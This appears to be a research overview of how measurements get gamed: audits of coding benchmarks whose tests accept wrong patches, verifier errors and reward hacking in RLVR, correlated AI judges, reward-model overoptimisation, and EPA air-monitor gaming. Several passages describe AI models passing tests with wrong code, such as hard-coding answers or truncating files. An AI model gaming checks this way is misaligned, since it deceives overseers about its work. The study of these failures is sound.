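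The compiler failed about 50 hidden tests, nearly all of them among the 61 that supply an invalid program and expect an error. The suite its developers used contains only valid programs. This is a failure of coverage, and SpecBench's visible tests did not reveal it either.

The remedy for broken software depends on why the agent produced it. Extra tests can redirect an agent that was neglecting part of the job, but they cannot give it an ability it lacks. One way to distinguish these causes would be to have the same agent build each system from the specification alone, without visible tests. If its scores on the hidden tests were just as low, the visible tests would not be to blame.

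### How often tests accept wrong programs

SpecBench's tasks were new, but test suites already used for training and evaluation also miss some incorrect code. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug reports, each with tests and the correct fix. An AI model tried to write a *patch* (a change to the code) that passed the tests without solving the problem. An attempt counted only if the patch behaved differently from the correct fix on the same inputs.

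Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4 per cent of the tasks and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8 per cent, so the same suite can look fairly sound or badly broken depending on which model attacks it. Both figures arguably overestimate what an ordinary agent would find, because the attacking model had access to part of the correct fix. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32 per cent. Different behaviour is also not always wrong. In Sonnet 5.5's main runs, only 21.8 per cent of tasks showed the difference on an input that the bug report mentions.

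Rajan also checked patches that had passed their tests and become training examples for an open coding model. AI reviewers judged 6.9 per cent of 873 examples to be wrong fixes, though the figure ranged from 6.4 to 10.5 per cent depending on the reviewers. The rates in two other public training sets were 5.4 and 2.3 per cent. One wrong fix recognised a test's random numbers and returned answers from a table, much like the false compiler.

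*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), another audit, reported a far higher figure, with 34.4 per cent of passing runs judged wrong. It examined 4,487 runs in which leading agents had passed the official tests of five benchmarks. For each run, one AI agent compared the program with the task description and wrote tests for requirements it suspected the program did not meet. A test was kept only if the reference solution passed it and a second agent agreed that the description required the behaviour. Counting the wrong runs as failures lowered the overall success rate from 50.6 to 33.2 per cent. In one case, a program had cut data off the end of a compressed file, which ruined the file but passed a test that checked only whether it was smaller.

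Both audits cover DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer programming tasks. Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5 per cent of passing runs there, whereas Rajan confirmed errors in 12 of 1,344 (0.9 per cent). They examined different runs, but much of the disagreement seems to be about what counts as an error. In Rajan's sample, 542 patches (40 per cent) gave a different answer from the reference on a requirement stated in the task. Two AI screeners agreed that 47 of those were wrong, and a strict final review upheld 12. Rajan calls the result a lower bound. The true rate probably lies between the two audits' figures, but it is hard to say where without human reviewers.

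### The difficulty of writing better tests

On three of the five benchmarks, Yao and colleagues compared tests written before and after anyone had seen the agents' programs. Extra tests written beforehand caught 13.4 per cent of the faulty runs found by the full audit. When the researchers added tests based on a few sampled programs per task and ran them on all the others, the share rose to 72.4 per cent. About half of the programs this sampling method rejected had passed the full audit, mainly because some task descriptions were ambiguous, so it probably rejected some correct programs too.

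The coverage models in the previous section take the list of aspects as given and deal with how many of them to measure. In practice, it is hard to list every aspect in advance. In these benchmarks, people found most of the missing requirements only when they looked at a program that had broken them.

New tests can also be wrong. Rajan had a model write tests to block known bad patches, and 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (61.9 per cent) wrongly rejected the correct fix. In one version of the experiment, a second model judged that the new tests had repaired 7 of 8 faulty tasks, but running the tests confirmed only 1. Results were much better when Rajan kept only tests that the correct fix passed and the bad patch failed, which produced working tests for 290 of 324 bad patches in one training set.

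Careful human work also leaves gaps in the tests. The maintainers of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then searched for wrong patches that would pass on a sample of 100 tasks from the repaired version, and found them for 23.

Fixing existing checks can also improve a test suite. In experiments with toy programming tasks, Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, began with a checker that passed 55 per cent of wrong programs. One of its faults was to accept printed text as proof that a program had computed the right result. Removing that loophole cut the figure to 26 per cent with no new tests, and adding hidden tests then cut it to zero. The zero applies only to the wrong programs that Ray generated, and Ray warns that checks can become so strict that they reject valid answers.

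### Do faulty tests spoil training?

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), an automatic check such as a test suite supplies the reward, so a wrong program that passes earns as much as a correct one. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured how much harm this does by training small language models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) on 250 short Python tasks. Some runs used the original suite, with about 3 tests per task, and others used a replacement with about 105. Zhang registered the main predictions and analysis in advance, which leaves less room to choose a flattering result.

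In the main model family, models trained on the original test suite earned 8.37 points more reward during training than those trained on the larger suite. On new tasks, they scored only 0.20 points lower, with a likely maximum deficit of 0.75 points. About half of the wrongly rewarded programs contained real errors. Most of the rest failed the larger suite because of faults in its tests or similar technicalities. Wrong passes did not become more common as training went on, even when Zhang doubled the length of training for two other model families. The models were already making the same mistakes before training.

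Here, increasing the number of tests roughly thirtyfold narrowed the gap almost entirely by lowering the proxy score. The training scores measured the models more accurately, but the models were hardly any better.

Theory offers a reason for the small effect. Suppose that a checker makes random mistakes, passing wrong answers at rate a and rejecting right ones at rate b. A right answer passes with probability 1 − b and a wrong one with probability a, so the average advantage of being right is

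J = 1 − a − b

According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), training still works when J is above zero, though usually more slowly. At or below zero, training stalls or makes the model worse. A checker that passes 20 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 10 per cent of right ones has a J of 0.7 (1 − 0.2 − 0.1), so a model can still learn from it. For the same J, passing wrong answers tends to do more damage than rejecting right ones.

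A model can't learn to exploit a checker's random errors, but many real errors follow a pattern it can learn. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the rate of errors matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger them. They describe an experiment on arithmetic problems in which the word "python" caused the checker to pass wrong answers. After training, the model answered 0.6 per cent of problems correctly, compared with 85.6 per cent under an accurate checker.

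Zhang's models made many different mistakes and showed no sign of finding such a trick. Larger models might find one, so the result is weak evidence about leading systems. The broader evidence is also limited because, of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used the Qwen family.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when reward can rise while correctness falls. Their checker passes every right answer and some wrong ones. If p is the share of all answers that pass, and q is the share of passing answers that are wrong, then

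share of correct answers = p × (1 − q)

Suppose that during training p, the share of answers that pass the tests, rises from 0.50 to 0.60, while q, the share of passing answers that are wrong, rises from 0.30 to 0.45. The reward goes up, but the share of correct answers falls from 35 to 33 per cent. The training record includes p but not q. Moya and colleagues prove that, without other information about correctness, the record is the same whether all the passing answers are right or some are wrong. Running the same checks more often therefore cannot distinguish the two cases.

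Checking some answers by other means can reduce metric gaming. Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace a series of digits, with a checker that looked only at the last two. To make cheating easy, they put a wrong answer with the right last two digits in each prompt and included examples of copying it in the model's earlier training. After ordinary RLVR, 99.4 per cent of the model's answers passed, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. In other runs, they checked a random quarter of the passing answers in full and used the results to adjust the training, which raised correctness to 95.2 per cent. Checking every passing answer in full raised it to 97.2 per cent.

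## Repeating a measurement: averaging, shared errors and extreme scores

Running the same test on the same program twice usually gives the same answer, so repeating it usually adds no information. Most other measurements vary from one reading to the next, and averaging several readings removes part of the error. Averaging removes less when the readings share more of their errors. How often a reading is wildly wrong also matters when an optimiser selects the highest scores.

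### What averaging removes

The error in each reading has two parts:

reading = target + shared error + own error

Averaging n readings partly cancels the errors specific to each one, reducing the variance from those errors to 1/n of its value for a single reading. It doesn't change the error that all the readings share. Suppose ten clerks time the same emergency visit from the moment the patient comes through the hospital door. Averaging their times reduces the effect of their stopwatch errors, but the average still leaves out the hour the patient spent in an ambulance outside.

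The correlation between two readings' errors, r, is the fraction of the error variance that they share. If each reading has an error variance of v, the errors of n readings add up to a total with variance n × v + n × (n − 1) × r × v, where the second term comes from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

v × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

An average of m independent readings would have a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent readings that n correlated ones are worth:

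effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

| Correlation of errors | 2 readings | 4 readings | 10 readings | 100 readings | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

The limit is 1/r. At a correlation of 0.5, four readings count as 1.6, and no number of them counts as more than 2.

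This limits how far anyone can trust a high score. In the earlier example, a hospital that scored 20 points above average was on average only 10 points better, because the error had the same spread as the target. Averaging four independent readings raises the 10 points to 16. With a correlation of 0.5 the figure is 12.3, and endless repetition would raise it only to 13.3. (Shared error also lengthens the time it takes to notice a growing gap.)

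The formula misses one kind of shared error, a bias that adds the same amount to every hospital's score. Such a bias makes all the hospitals look better than they are, but it doesn't change their ranking or r.

### How independent are AI judges?

AI developers often use language models to grade other models' answers, and some combine the verdicts of several judges in the hope that their mistakes will differ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven companies. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of the 100 people who had labelled each pair as the right answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of unlimited size would count as about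 2.6.

The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8 per cent. In a simulation where the judges were individually just as accurate but erred independently, the panel scored about 94 per cent. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

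Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The correlation averaged 0.39 between judges from different companies and 0.44 between judges from the same company, and the most strongly correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. More sophisticated vote weighting didn't help much either. Halving the average correlation would raise the effective number of judges to about 3.5, which adding more judges could not achieve at the present correlation.

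Some of these errors are debatable, since people disagreed about many of the pairs. But the effective number was still only 2.7 on pairs where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, and 2.0 on a separate task with definite answers. Kohli roughly estimates that ten human annotators count as four to six. The judges are older models, and newer ones presumably make fewer mistakes, though their mistakes may not be more varied.

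### Light and heavy tails

The effective number indicates the typical size of an error, but an optimiser picks the highest scores, so its results depend on how common very large errors are.

An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as the size grows. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed, and an error five times the usual spread occurs about once in 3.5 million readings. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so they include crashes that would be almost impossible under a normal distribution.

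A high score can come from a high target value, a large error or some of each. When both are normally distributed, the most likely explanation is a moderate amount of each, because an extreme value of either is rare. When the error is heavy-tailed, a single very large error is more likely.

In the table below, the target and the light-tailed error each follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The heavy-tailed error is never negative, and its chance of exceeding x is 1/(1 + x)² for any x ≥ 0.

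| Candidates who score above | Their average target, light-tailed error | Their average target, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.10 |

Stricter selection keeps yielding better candidates with the light-tailed error, but with the heavy-tailed error, candidates who score above 20 are barely better than candidates chosen at random.

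*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results when the target and error are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed and the target's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average target of the selected candidates falls back to the average for all candidates as the threshold rises. This is the catastrophe in the title, though it leaves the selected candidates no worse on average than random ones. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the target has no upper limit, the average target of the selected candidates rises without limit.

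They also show that a common safeguard in AI training, penalising a model for moving away from its original behaviour, can fail. If the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a model can still get a very high average reward by behaving normally almost all the time and very occasionally producing an answer whose reward is far too high. Because these answers are so rare, the penalty is close to zero.

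### When the error depends on the target

Independence is the weakest assumption in these results. People who do a job badly have the most to gain from faking the score, and a report written to mislead can fool a reviewer who is reliable on honest reports. Such manipulation does not behave like independent noise. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models seem to violate the assumption.

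One of their examples shows how fragile the good result is. Suppose that the target has a spread of 1 and every candidate's score contains an independent normal error with a spread of 2. Strict selection then finds better and better candidates. Now remove the error for everyone except middling candidates, whose targets lie within 1 of the average. Measurement has improved, yet the strictest selection now finds candidates with a target of only about 1. Almost all the very high scores belong to middling candidates with large errors. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is 1, because the better middling candidates need smaller errors to reach the threshold.)

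Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out what happens when target and error are related. If both are normal, the rule for marking down high scores still applies, but k, the number that multiplies a candidate's lead over the average, becomes

k = (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Here a is the variance of the target, b is the variance of the error, and c is their covariance, which is negative when worse candidates tend to have larger errors. When c is zero, this reduces to the earlier rule. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that selection stays useful as long as the target varies more than the error. If the error varies more, k can be negative, even when the tails are light. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, k is −0.25, so candidates who score 20 points above average are, on average, 5 points below average on the target.

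They also give a heavy-tailed example in which low target values occur with large errors. Selection then drives the target to its minimum, and it does so faster when the error's tail is lighter, which is the opposite of what the independent case would suggest.

That example counts against the view of Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, that the relative thickness of the two tails mainly determines whether optimisation helps or harms. They argue that nobody can write down everything people want from a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can know in advance how the error behaves or when optimisation will become harmful. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on how hard they optimise such systems.

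The argument about advance knowledge is convincing, but it doesn't show that harm is the likely default. For that claim, Maier and colleagues rely mainly on the number of ways a proxy can diverge from what people want. The argument also doesn't rule out noticing the turning point during optimisation by checking a held-out measurement. Maier and colleagues would answer that a sufficiently capable system might resist correction by then, so the disagreement is partly about whether developers could still correct it.

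### Mean or median

Averaging does little to thin heavy tails. Suppose errors are independent and the chance that one exceeds a large value x is about 1/x², which gives a *tail exponent* of 2. For the mean of five readings to be off by x, the errors must add up to 5x, most likely because one reading is off by 5x. Each reading has about a 1/(25x²) chance of that, so the chance that at least one of the five is off by that much is about 1/(5x²). Extreme errors are a fifth as likely as with a single reading, but the exponent is still 2.

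The median of five readings, the middle one, is off by more than x only if at least three readings are. There are ten ways to choose three readings out of five, so the chance is about

10 × (1/x²)³ = 10/x⁶

The tail exponent has risen from 2 to 6.

| Error larger than | One reading | Mean of five | Median of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 100 billion |

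A tail with exponent 6 is still heavy, because any power of x falls more slowly than an exponential. Selection would still end up choosing errors, but it would have to be far stronger.

When errors are normally distributed, the median needs roughly one and a half times as many readings as the mean for the same precision. It also protects only against errors that affect a minority of the readings. If a shared error distorts three of the five readings, the median is wrong too.

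*RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) compared the two approaches on panels of AI judges that grade several qualities of an answer at once. Such judges sometimes fail completely, as when software cannot read a judge's output and records a zero for every quality. This happened in up to a third of cases for the smallest judge on one set of prompts, but the average across all 13 judges was 3.4 per cent on one benchmark and 0.6 per cent on another.

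They replaced the mean with the geometric median, the set of scores with the smallest total distance from the judges' scores, and then deliberately corrupted some of the scores. The geometric median did better whenever the corruption was biased, by about 19 per cent in one kind of test and by orders of magnitude when the corruption was heavy-tailed. The mean did better when the noise was normally distributed. These results are good evidence about judges that break down, but weaker evidence about working judges that share a bias, which was the problem in Kohli's panel.

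### What happens under heavy optimisation

Researchers can observe the effects of selection by training a language model against a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* introduced the design that later experiments of this kind followed in 2022. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers required, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human raters. The researchers used it to compare pairs of answers and trained proxy reward models, most of them much smaller, on these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which served as the target.

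They tried reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Under both methods, the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model has moved from its original behaviour, the fitted curves are

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

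reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Roughly, α describes how fast the gold score improves at first, and β describes how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

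Larger proxies had a smaller β. Training the proxy on more comparisons also raised the gold score and narrowed the gap, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, the proxies were little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not change the gold score, whereas using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. In the terms used above, a second pass over the same comparison is a repetition with r = 1.

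Independent, light-tailed noise cannot explain why the gold score eventually fell, because with such noise it would have kept rising with the proxy, only more slowly. Heavy tails are one possible explanation, but Kwa and colleagues looked for them in two open reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. They suggest instead that the errors depend on the target, so that answers that score well because of a reward model's mistakes also tend to be bad. That seems plausible, but the models they tested were fairly small, and they could search only a tiny fraction of the possible answers.

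### Ensembles of reward models

Averaging several reward models might leave fewer errors for training to exploit than using one. Coste and colleagues (2023) used artificial preference labels and argued that such *ensembles* were an effective remedy. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used human preferences in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) and were less optimistic.

They trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random starting point and their random sample of the training text. They made five reward models from each, giving 25 per task and model size. On ordinary test data, the 25 were almost equally accurate. When answers were chosen for their high scores from one reward model, the others gave those answers lower scores, especially the ones built from a different language model.

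Eisenstein and colleagues then combined reward models in groups of five and used them to choose the best of many candidate summaries. With a single reward model, the chosen summary beat one from the unoptimised model 85.3 per cent of the time. Five reward models built on the same original model raised this to 87.3 per cent, and five built on different ones raised it to 90 per cent. The results were similar whether the researchers used the mean, the median or a more cautious combination of the scores. This suggests that the remaining errors were mostly shared, since the median helps most when only one reward model in the group is badly wrong.

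All five members shared some errors. After training for helpfulness, about half of the answers were formatted as lists, compared with about 8 per cent in the human preference data. In another task, summaries doubled in length. Models trained to write factually accurate summaries learned to keep them short and leave out numbers. The larger reward model that the researchers used for evaluation had the same weakness. It was trained on the same preferences and detected less reward hacking than a judge that was not trained on them.

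Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, explain why a larger ensemble would not fix this. In their model, training shifts a language model towards high-reward answers, and a penalty of strength λ holds it near its original behaviour. Take two equally good answers that were equally likely at the start. If the reward model overrates one of them by N, training makes that answer more likely than the other by a factor of

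e^(N/λ)

When N is 2, the factor is about 7 at λ = 1 and about 55 at λ = 0.5, so modest errors become important once developers relax the penalty. Averaging n reward models shrinks their independent errors in proportion to 1/√n, but leaves any bias they share. As n grows, the trained model approaches the result of optimising that shared bias. For example, if every reward model scores lists too highly, the trained model will still produce lists. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test ensembles, but their theorem matches what Eisenstein and colleagues observed.

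### Collecting fresh labels

A reward model learns from answers that a language model gave before training. As training changes the answers, the reward model has to judge ones unlike any it has seen. Developers can respond by collecting new comparisons of the current answers, retraining the reward model and repeating the cycle. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* predicted that k such rounds would raise the final gold score by

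β × d × log k

Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so the fifth to eighth rounds together add only as much as the second did. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter language model and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank with each round. After a single round, heavy optimisation pushed the gold score below its starting level. When the researchers restarted the language model from its original state in each round, the gold score stayed positive after four rounds even under heavy optimisation. But the gains faded after the third round, and some of the gap remained.

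Training the reward model on the comparisons from all the rounds worked best. Using only the newest comparisons, or a mixed sample the size of one round, was worse. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds was no better than using the latest one, although ensembles of larger reward models came close to training on all the comparisons. Restarting the language model also mattered, because one that continued from an over-optimised version of itself often failed to recover, even with a better reward model.

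Of these remedies, fresh labels on current answers have the best experimental support, at least for small models. But in both experiments the gold model is the target and also supplies the labels, so the labels cannot be systematically wrong, as human ratings can be. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* mentions a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. More ratings from people who saw the same illusion would have rewarded the same behavior again.

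## When and where measurements are taken

Averaging repeated readings helps only if conditions during the readings are typical. People who know when or where a reading will happen can improve conditions just for that reading, as English hospitals did when they brought in extra staff while the government measured waiting times. US air-quality monitoring is an unusually good case for studying this, because satellites observe pollution on days when many ground monitors are off.

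### One day in six

Under the Clean Air Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on outdoor air pollution, and state and local agencies run the monitors used to determine whether each county meets those limits. The target is healthy air throughout the county every day, while the proxy is the pollution recorded at the monitors on the days they run.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, studied the monitoring of particulate matter, the tiny particles of soot, dust and chemicals that people breathe in. Most monitors drew air through a filter, which a technician had to collect and send to a laboratory. According to EPA figures from 1993, this cost about $21,000 a year per site if the monitor ran one day in six, and $41,000 if it ran daily. Running roughly 600 sites on the one-in-six schedule therefore saved about $12 million a year, when the whole network cost $48 million.

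A six-day interval is sensible because it moves through the week, whereas a seven-day interval would always fall on the same weekday, as Zou explained in an interview with Resources for the Future, a research institute. But the EPA published the calendar a year ahead, so any factory or city government could look up the measurement days.

When a county fails the standard, its state must write a stricter plan, with more inspections and larger fines. New factories there have to install the cleanest available technology whatever it costs, and prolonged failure can block federal highway money. Zou cites an estimate that failing the standard costs manufacturers about $20 billion a year in revenue nationally.

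To see what happened on the other five days, Zou used data from a NASA satellite that passed over at about 10:30 each morning. The data cover 1,193 sites that monitored one day in six, from 2001 to 2013. Particulate pollution was 1.6 per cent lower on monitored days than on unmonitored ones, which is about the usual difference between weekends and weekdays. The gap was more than 7 per cent when a county's fine-particle level in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, then 15 micrograms per cubic metre. When the air had recently been clean, there was almost no gap.

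These percentages amount to small errors in the official record. If pollution is 1.6 per cent higher on five days out of six, the true average is about 1.3 per cent above the recorded one, or 0.2 micrograms for a county recorded at the limit. If a gap of 7 per cent lasted all year, the error would be about 0.9 micrograms. Errors of this size matter only for counties close to the limit, but those counties have the strongest reason to game the schedule.

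### Why the pattern points to gaming

Hardly anything else follows a six-day cycle. Weather doesn't, and traffic and factory shifts follow the seven-day week. Zou also looked at places where nobody had a reason to behave differently on the calendar's monitored days:

- Around sites that measured every day, pollution was no lower on those days than on others.
- More than 800 sites that measured hazardous pollutants mostly followed the same calendar, but no air-quality standard applied to their readings. They had no gap either.
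- The gap around 490 one-in-six sites was about 2.1 per cent while they operated. It closed after they shut down, although the calendar continued elsewhere.

After the shutdowns, pollution rose on what would have been the monitored days and barely changed on the rest. This suggests that people had been cutting pollution on monitored days without moving it to other days, so the air did improve a little. With a gap of 1.6 per cent, average pollution was about 0.3 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, while recorded pollution was 1.6 per cent lower.

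It is harder to say who was responsible. These monitors measure an area's combined emissions, so a factory that cut back for a day would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every other polluter. Zou suspects that local governments helped coordinate the cuts, since they bear part of the penalty and follow pollution levels daily. When they expect bad air, they also issue public warnings asking people to drive less. Zou examined 6,232 of these warnings from 2004 to 2013 and found they were 10 per cent more likely on monitored days.

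That is direct evidence of local governments responding to the schedule, but it explains little of the overall gap because there were only about 100 extra warnings nationwide over ten years. Industry may account for more. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers. Unlike coal power plants, which often run around the clock, these manufacturers typically run at about 60 per cent of capacity and can easily move production from one day to another. This is a correlation between counties, and Zou did not observe any factory changing its output.

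### Monitors that go offline before bad days

Air monitors scheduled to run every day still miss some days. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) used estimates of fine-particle pollution around 1,187 sites from 2014 to 2020 to compare days when monitors were running with days when they were not. Pollution was on average about 4 per cent higher when daily monitors were offline and 9 per cent higher when monitors scheduled to run every third day were offline. The result for monitors scheduled to run every sixth day was inconclusive.

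Zou found no gap at daily sites, but sorted the days by the published calendar, which makes no difference to a monitor that runs every day. The inspectors sorted them by whether the monitor had produced any data, which may explain why their figure for daily sites differs. A daily site goes offline because of a breakdown, maintenance, a power cut or a decision to switch it off, and the air on those days may not be typical.

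In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) had already found signs that some local agencies switch monitors off when they expect bad air. The rules allow such gaps: a monitor can typically miss up to a quarter of its scheduled readings in each three-month period, and the EPA leaves the missing days out of the average. In many states, the agency that runs the monitors also forecasts pollution.

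Mu and colleagues give the example of a monitor on the roof of a firehouse in Jersey City. In September 2013, officials closed two lanes leading to the nearby George Washington Bridge as political revenge, which caused days of traffic jams. The monitor recorded nothing for 13 days around that time, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA investigated and blamed faulty equipment. Mu and colleagues do not claim to know what happened that week, but they checked the monitor's record around 21 pollution warnings between 2007 and 2014. It normally produced data on 88 per cent of days. On the day of a warning and the day before, the figure was almost 29 percentage points lower.

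They then ran the same test on 1,359 monitors and flagged 11.7 per cent as unusual, when chance alone would produce about 5 per cent. The excess came from monitors that recorded less, not more, around warnings, though the typical monitor showed no drop. Fourteen metropolitan areas contained 60 per cent of the flagged monitors. In the Phoenix area, the test flagged 23 of 86 monitors. Monitors in counties failing a standard were over 50 per cent more likely to be flagged.

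EPA officials suggested an innocent explanation, that agencies were taking monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for the bad air. Mu and colleagues reply that the monitors then missed the pollution peaks, which defeats the purpose of the maintenance. They also found that weather did not predict which days would have missing data. Their evidence is strong enough to justify investigating the monitors they flagged, though some will have been flagged by chance.

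The inspectors' site-by-site results also suggest that only a minority of daily sites have the problem. Of 609 daily sites, 22 had significantly dirtier air when offline, but 24 had significantly dirtier air when running. By contrast, of 423 sites with intermittent schedules, 151 had dirtier air when offline and only 17 when running.

The inspectors' averages of 4 and 9 per cent are less reliable than Zou's estimates. Their calculation did not adjust for season, weather, wildfires or differences between sites, so it would give the same result if monitors in dirtier places broke down more often. The pollution estimates also drew partly on readings from ground monitors, which could shift the estimates on days when a monitor was off. Zou found a gap of less than 0.3 per cent at one-in-three sites, too small to distinguish from zero. The EPA said its own analyses did not support the inspectors'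 findings, but did not share those analyses with them.

Even small errors can change a county's legal status. The inspectors found 173 sites where the air was dirtier when monitors were offline. Of these, 31 (18 per cent) would switch from meeting the fine-particle limit to failing it once the difference was taken into account. Those 31 sites are about 3.5 per cent of the 877 screened. The inspectors used the stricter limit of 9 micrograms that the EPA adopted in 2024. The EPA Office of Inspector General stressed that the results do not indicate "malicious behavior at any specific site".

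It recommended giving the monitoring calendar only to the agencies and laboratories that need it, and regularly screening monitors against independent estimates of pollution. The EPA stopped posting the calendar publicly in December 2024 and promised a screening tool for fine particles by the end of January 2026. Manual audits cover too little data to replace this screening. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's agency, EPA staff examined about 20 data points, while the agency would have submitted an estimated 446,000 on fine particles alone over the three years that such an audit covers.

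### Filling in the missing days

Another remedy is to penalize agencies for missing data. Suppose a monitor should run for 90 days, and pollution is 10 micrograms on 80 of them and 40 on the other ten. The true average is 13.3. An agency that switches the monitor off on the ten bad days reports an average of 10, and its record is still 89 per cent complete, well above the required 75.

The EPA treats power plants more strictly. Its Acid Rain Program requires them to measure their sulphur dioxide emissions continuously. If a plant records less than 90 per cent of its hours, the EPA fills the missing ones with the highest value from the previous 720 hours. Plants in the programme recorded about 99.4 per cent of the required data from 2015 to 2019. Mu and colleagues attribute much of this to the rule, though automated equipment and other rules may also have contributed.

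In the 90-day example, suppose the monitor records one bad day and misses the other nine. Filling those nine days with the highest recent reading, 40, brings the average back to 13.3, so the agency gains nothing by missing them. Under this rule, missing an ordinary day would raise its average. But the rule works only if the monitor catches some of the bad periods. If it is off for all ten bad days, the highest reading on record is 10, and the rule changes nothing.

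Readings from elsewhere avoid that weakness. Mu and colleagues filled gaps with a weighted average of other monitors within 20 miles. These estimates closely matched real readings where both were available, but they covered only 39 per cent of the missing days. A model based partly on satellite data covered them all. The weighted averages put pollution at the flagged monitors above 15 micrograms on 23 per cent of the missing days. At other monitors, pollution appeared similar on missing and recorded days. Mu and colleagues suggest that even imperfect estimates could trigger an investigation.

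### Announced, random and secret schedules

If people game a published monitoring calendar, measuring on random days makes the readings representative, but it does not always make the air cleaner.

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, analyses the choice by comparing exams to speed traps. Suppose that a factory saves some amount of money on each day that it pollutes, and pays a fine of 10 if a monitor is running at the time. The regulator can afford to measure one day in six. If it announces the day, the factory will be clean on that day as long as the fine exceeds the saving, and will pollute on the other five. If the day is random, the factory compares its saving with the expected fine:

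expected fine = chance of measurement × fine = 1/6 × 10 = 1.67

A factory that saves less than 1.67 a day will always be clean, and one that saves more will always pollute.

As an intermediate option, the regulator can announce that it will measure on one of three particular days without saying which. The expected fine is then 3.33 on each of those days and zero on the other three.

| Saving from a day of polluting | Clean days out of 6, announced day | Clean days, random day | Clean days, one of three announced days |
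|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Random measurement is best for the factory that can clean up cheaply and worst for the one that saves 3. Lazear reaches a similar conclusion about exams. Students who find learning difficult do better if teachers announce exactly what the test will cover, because they would give up if they could be tested on everything. More able students learn more when the requirements are less precise.

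The intermediate option resembles a police crackdown, in which officers watch a road intensively for a while and then leave. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) show in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* that crackdowns at random times can be part of a police force's best strategy, and they find support for their theory in Belgian traffic data.

The factory that saves 3 also shows why a smaller proxy-target gap is not always an improvement. When the measurement day is announced, the factory pollutes on five days out of six, but every reading is clean. A random day makes the readings accurate, but the air is worse because the factory now pollutes every day. Accurate readings may still be better in the long run, because the regulator can respond to them by raising the fine or measuring more often.

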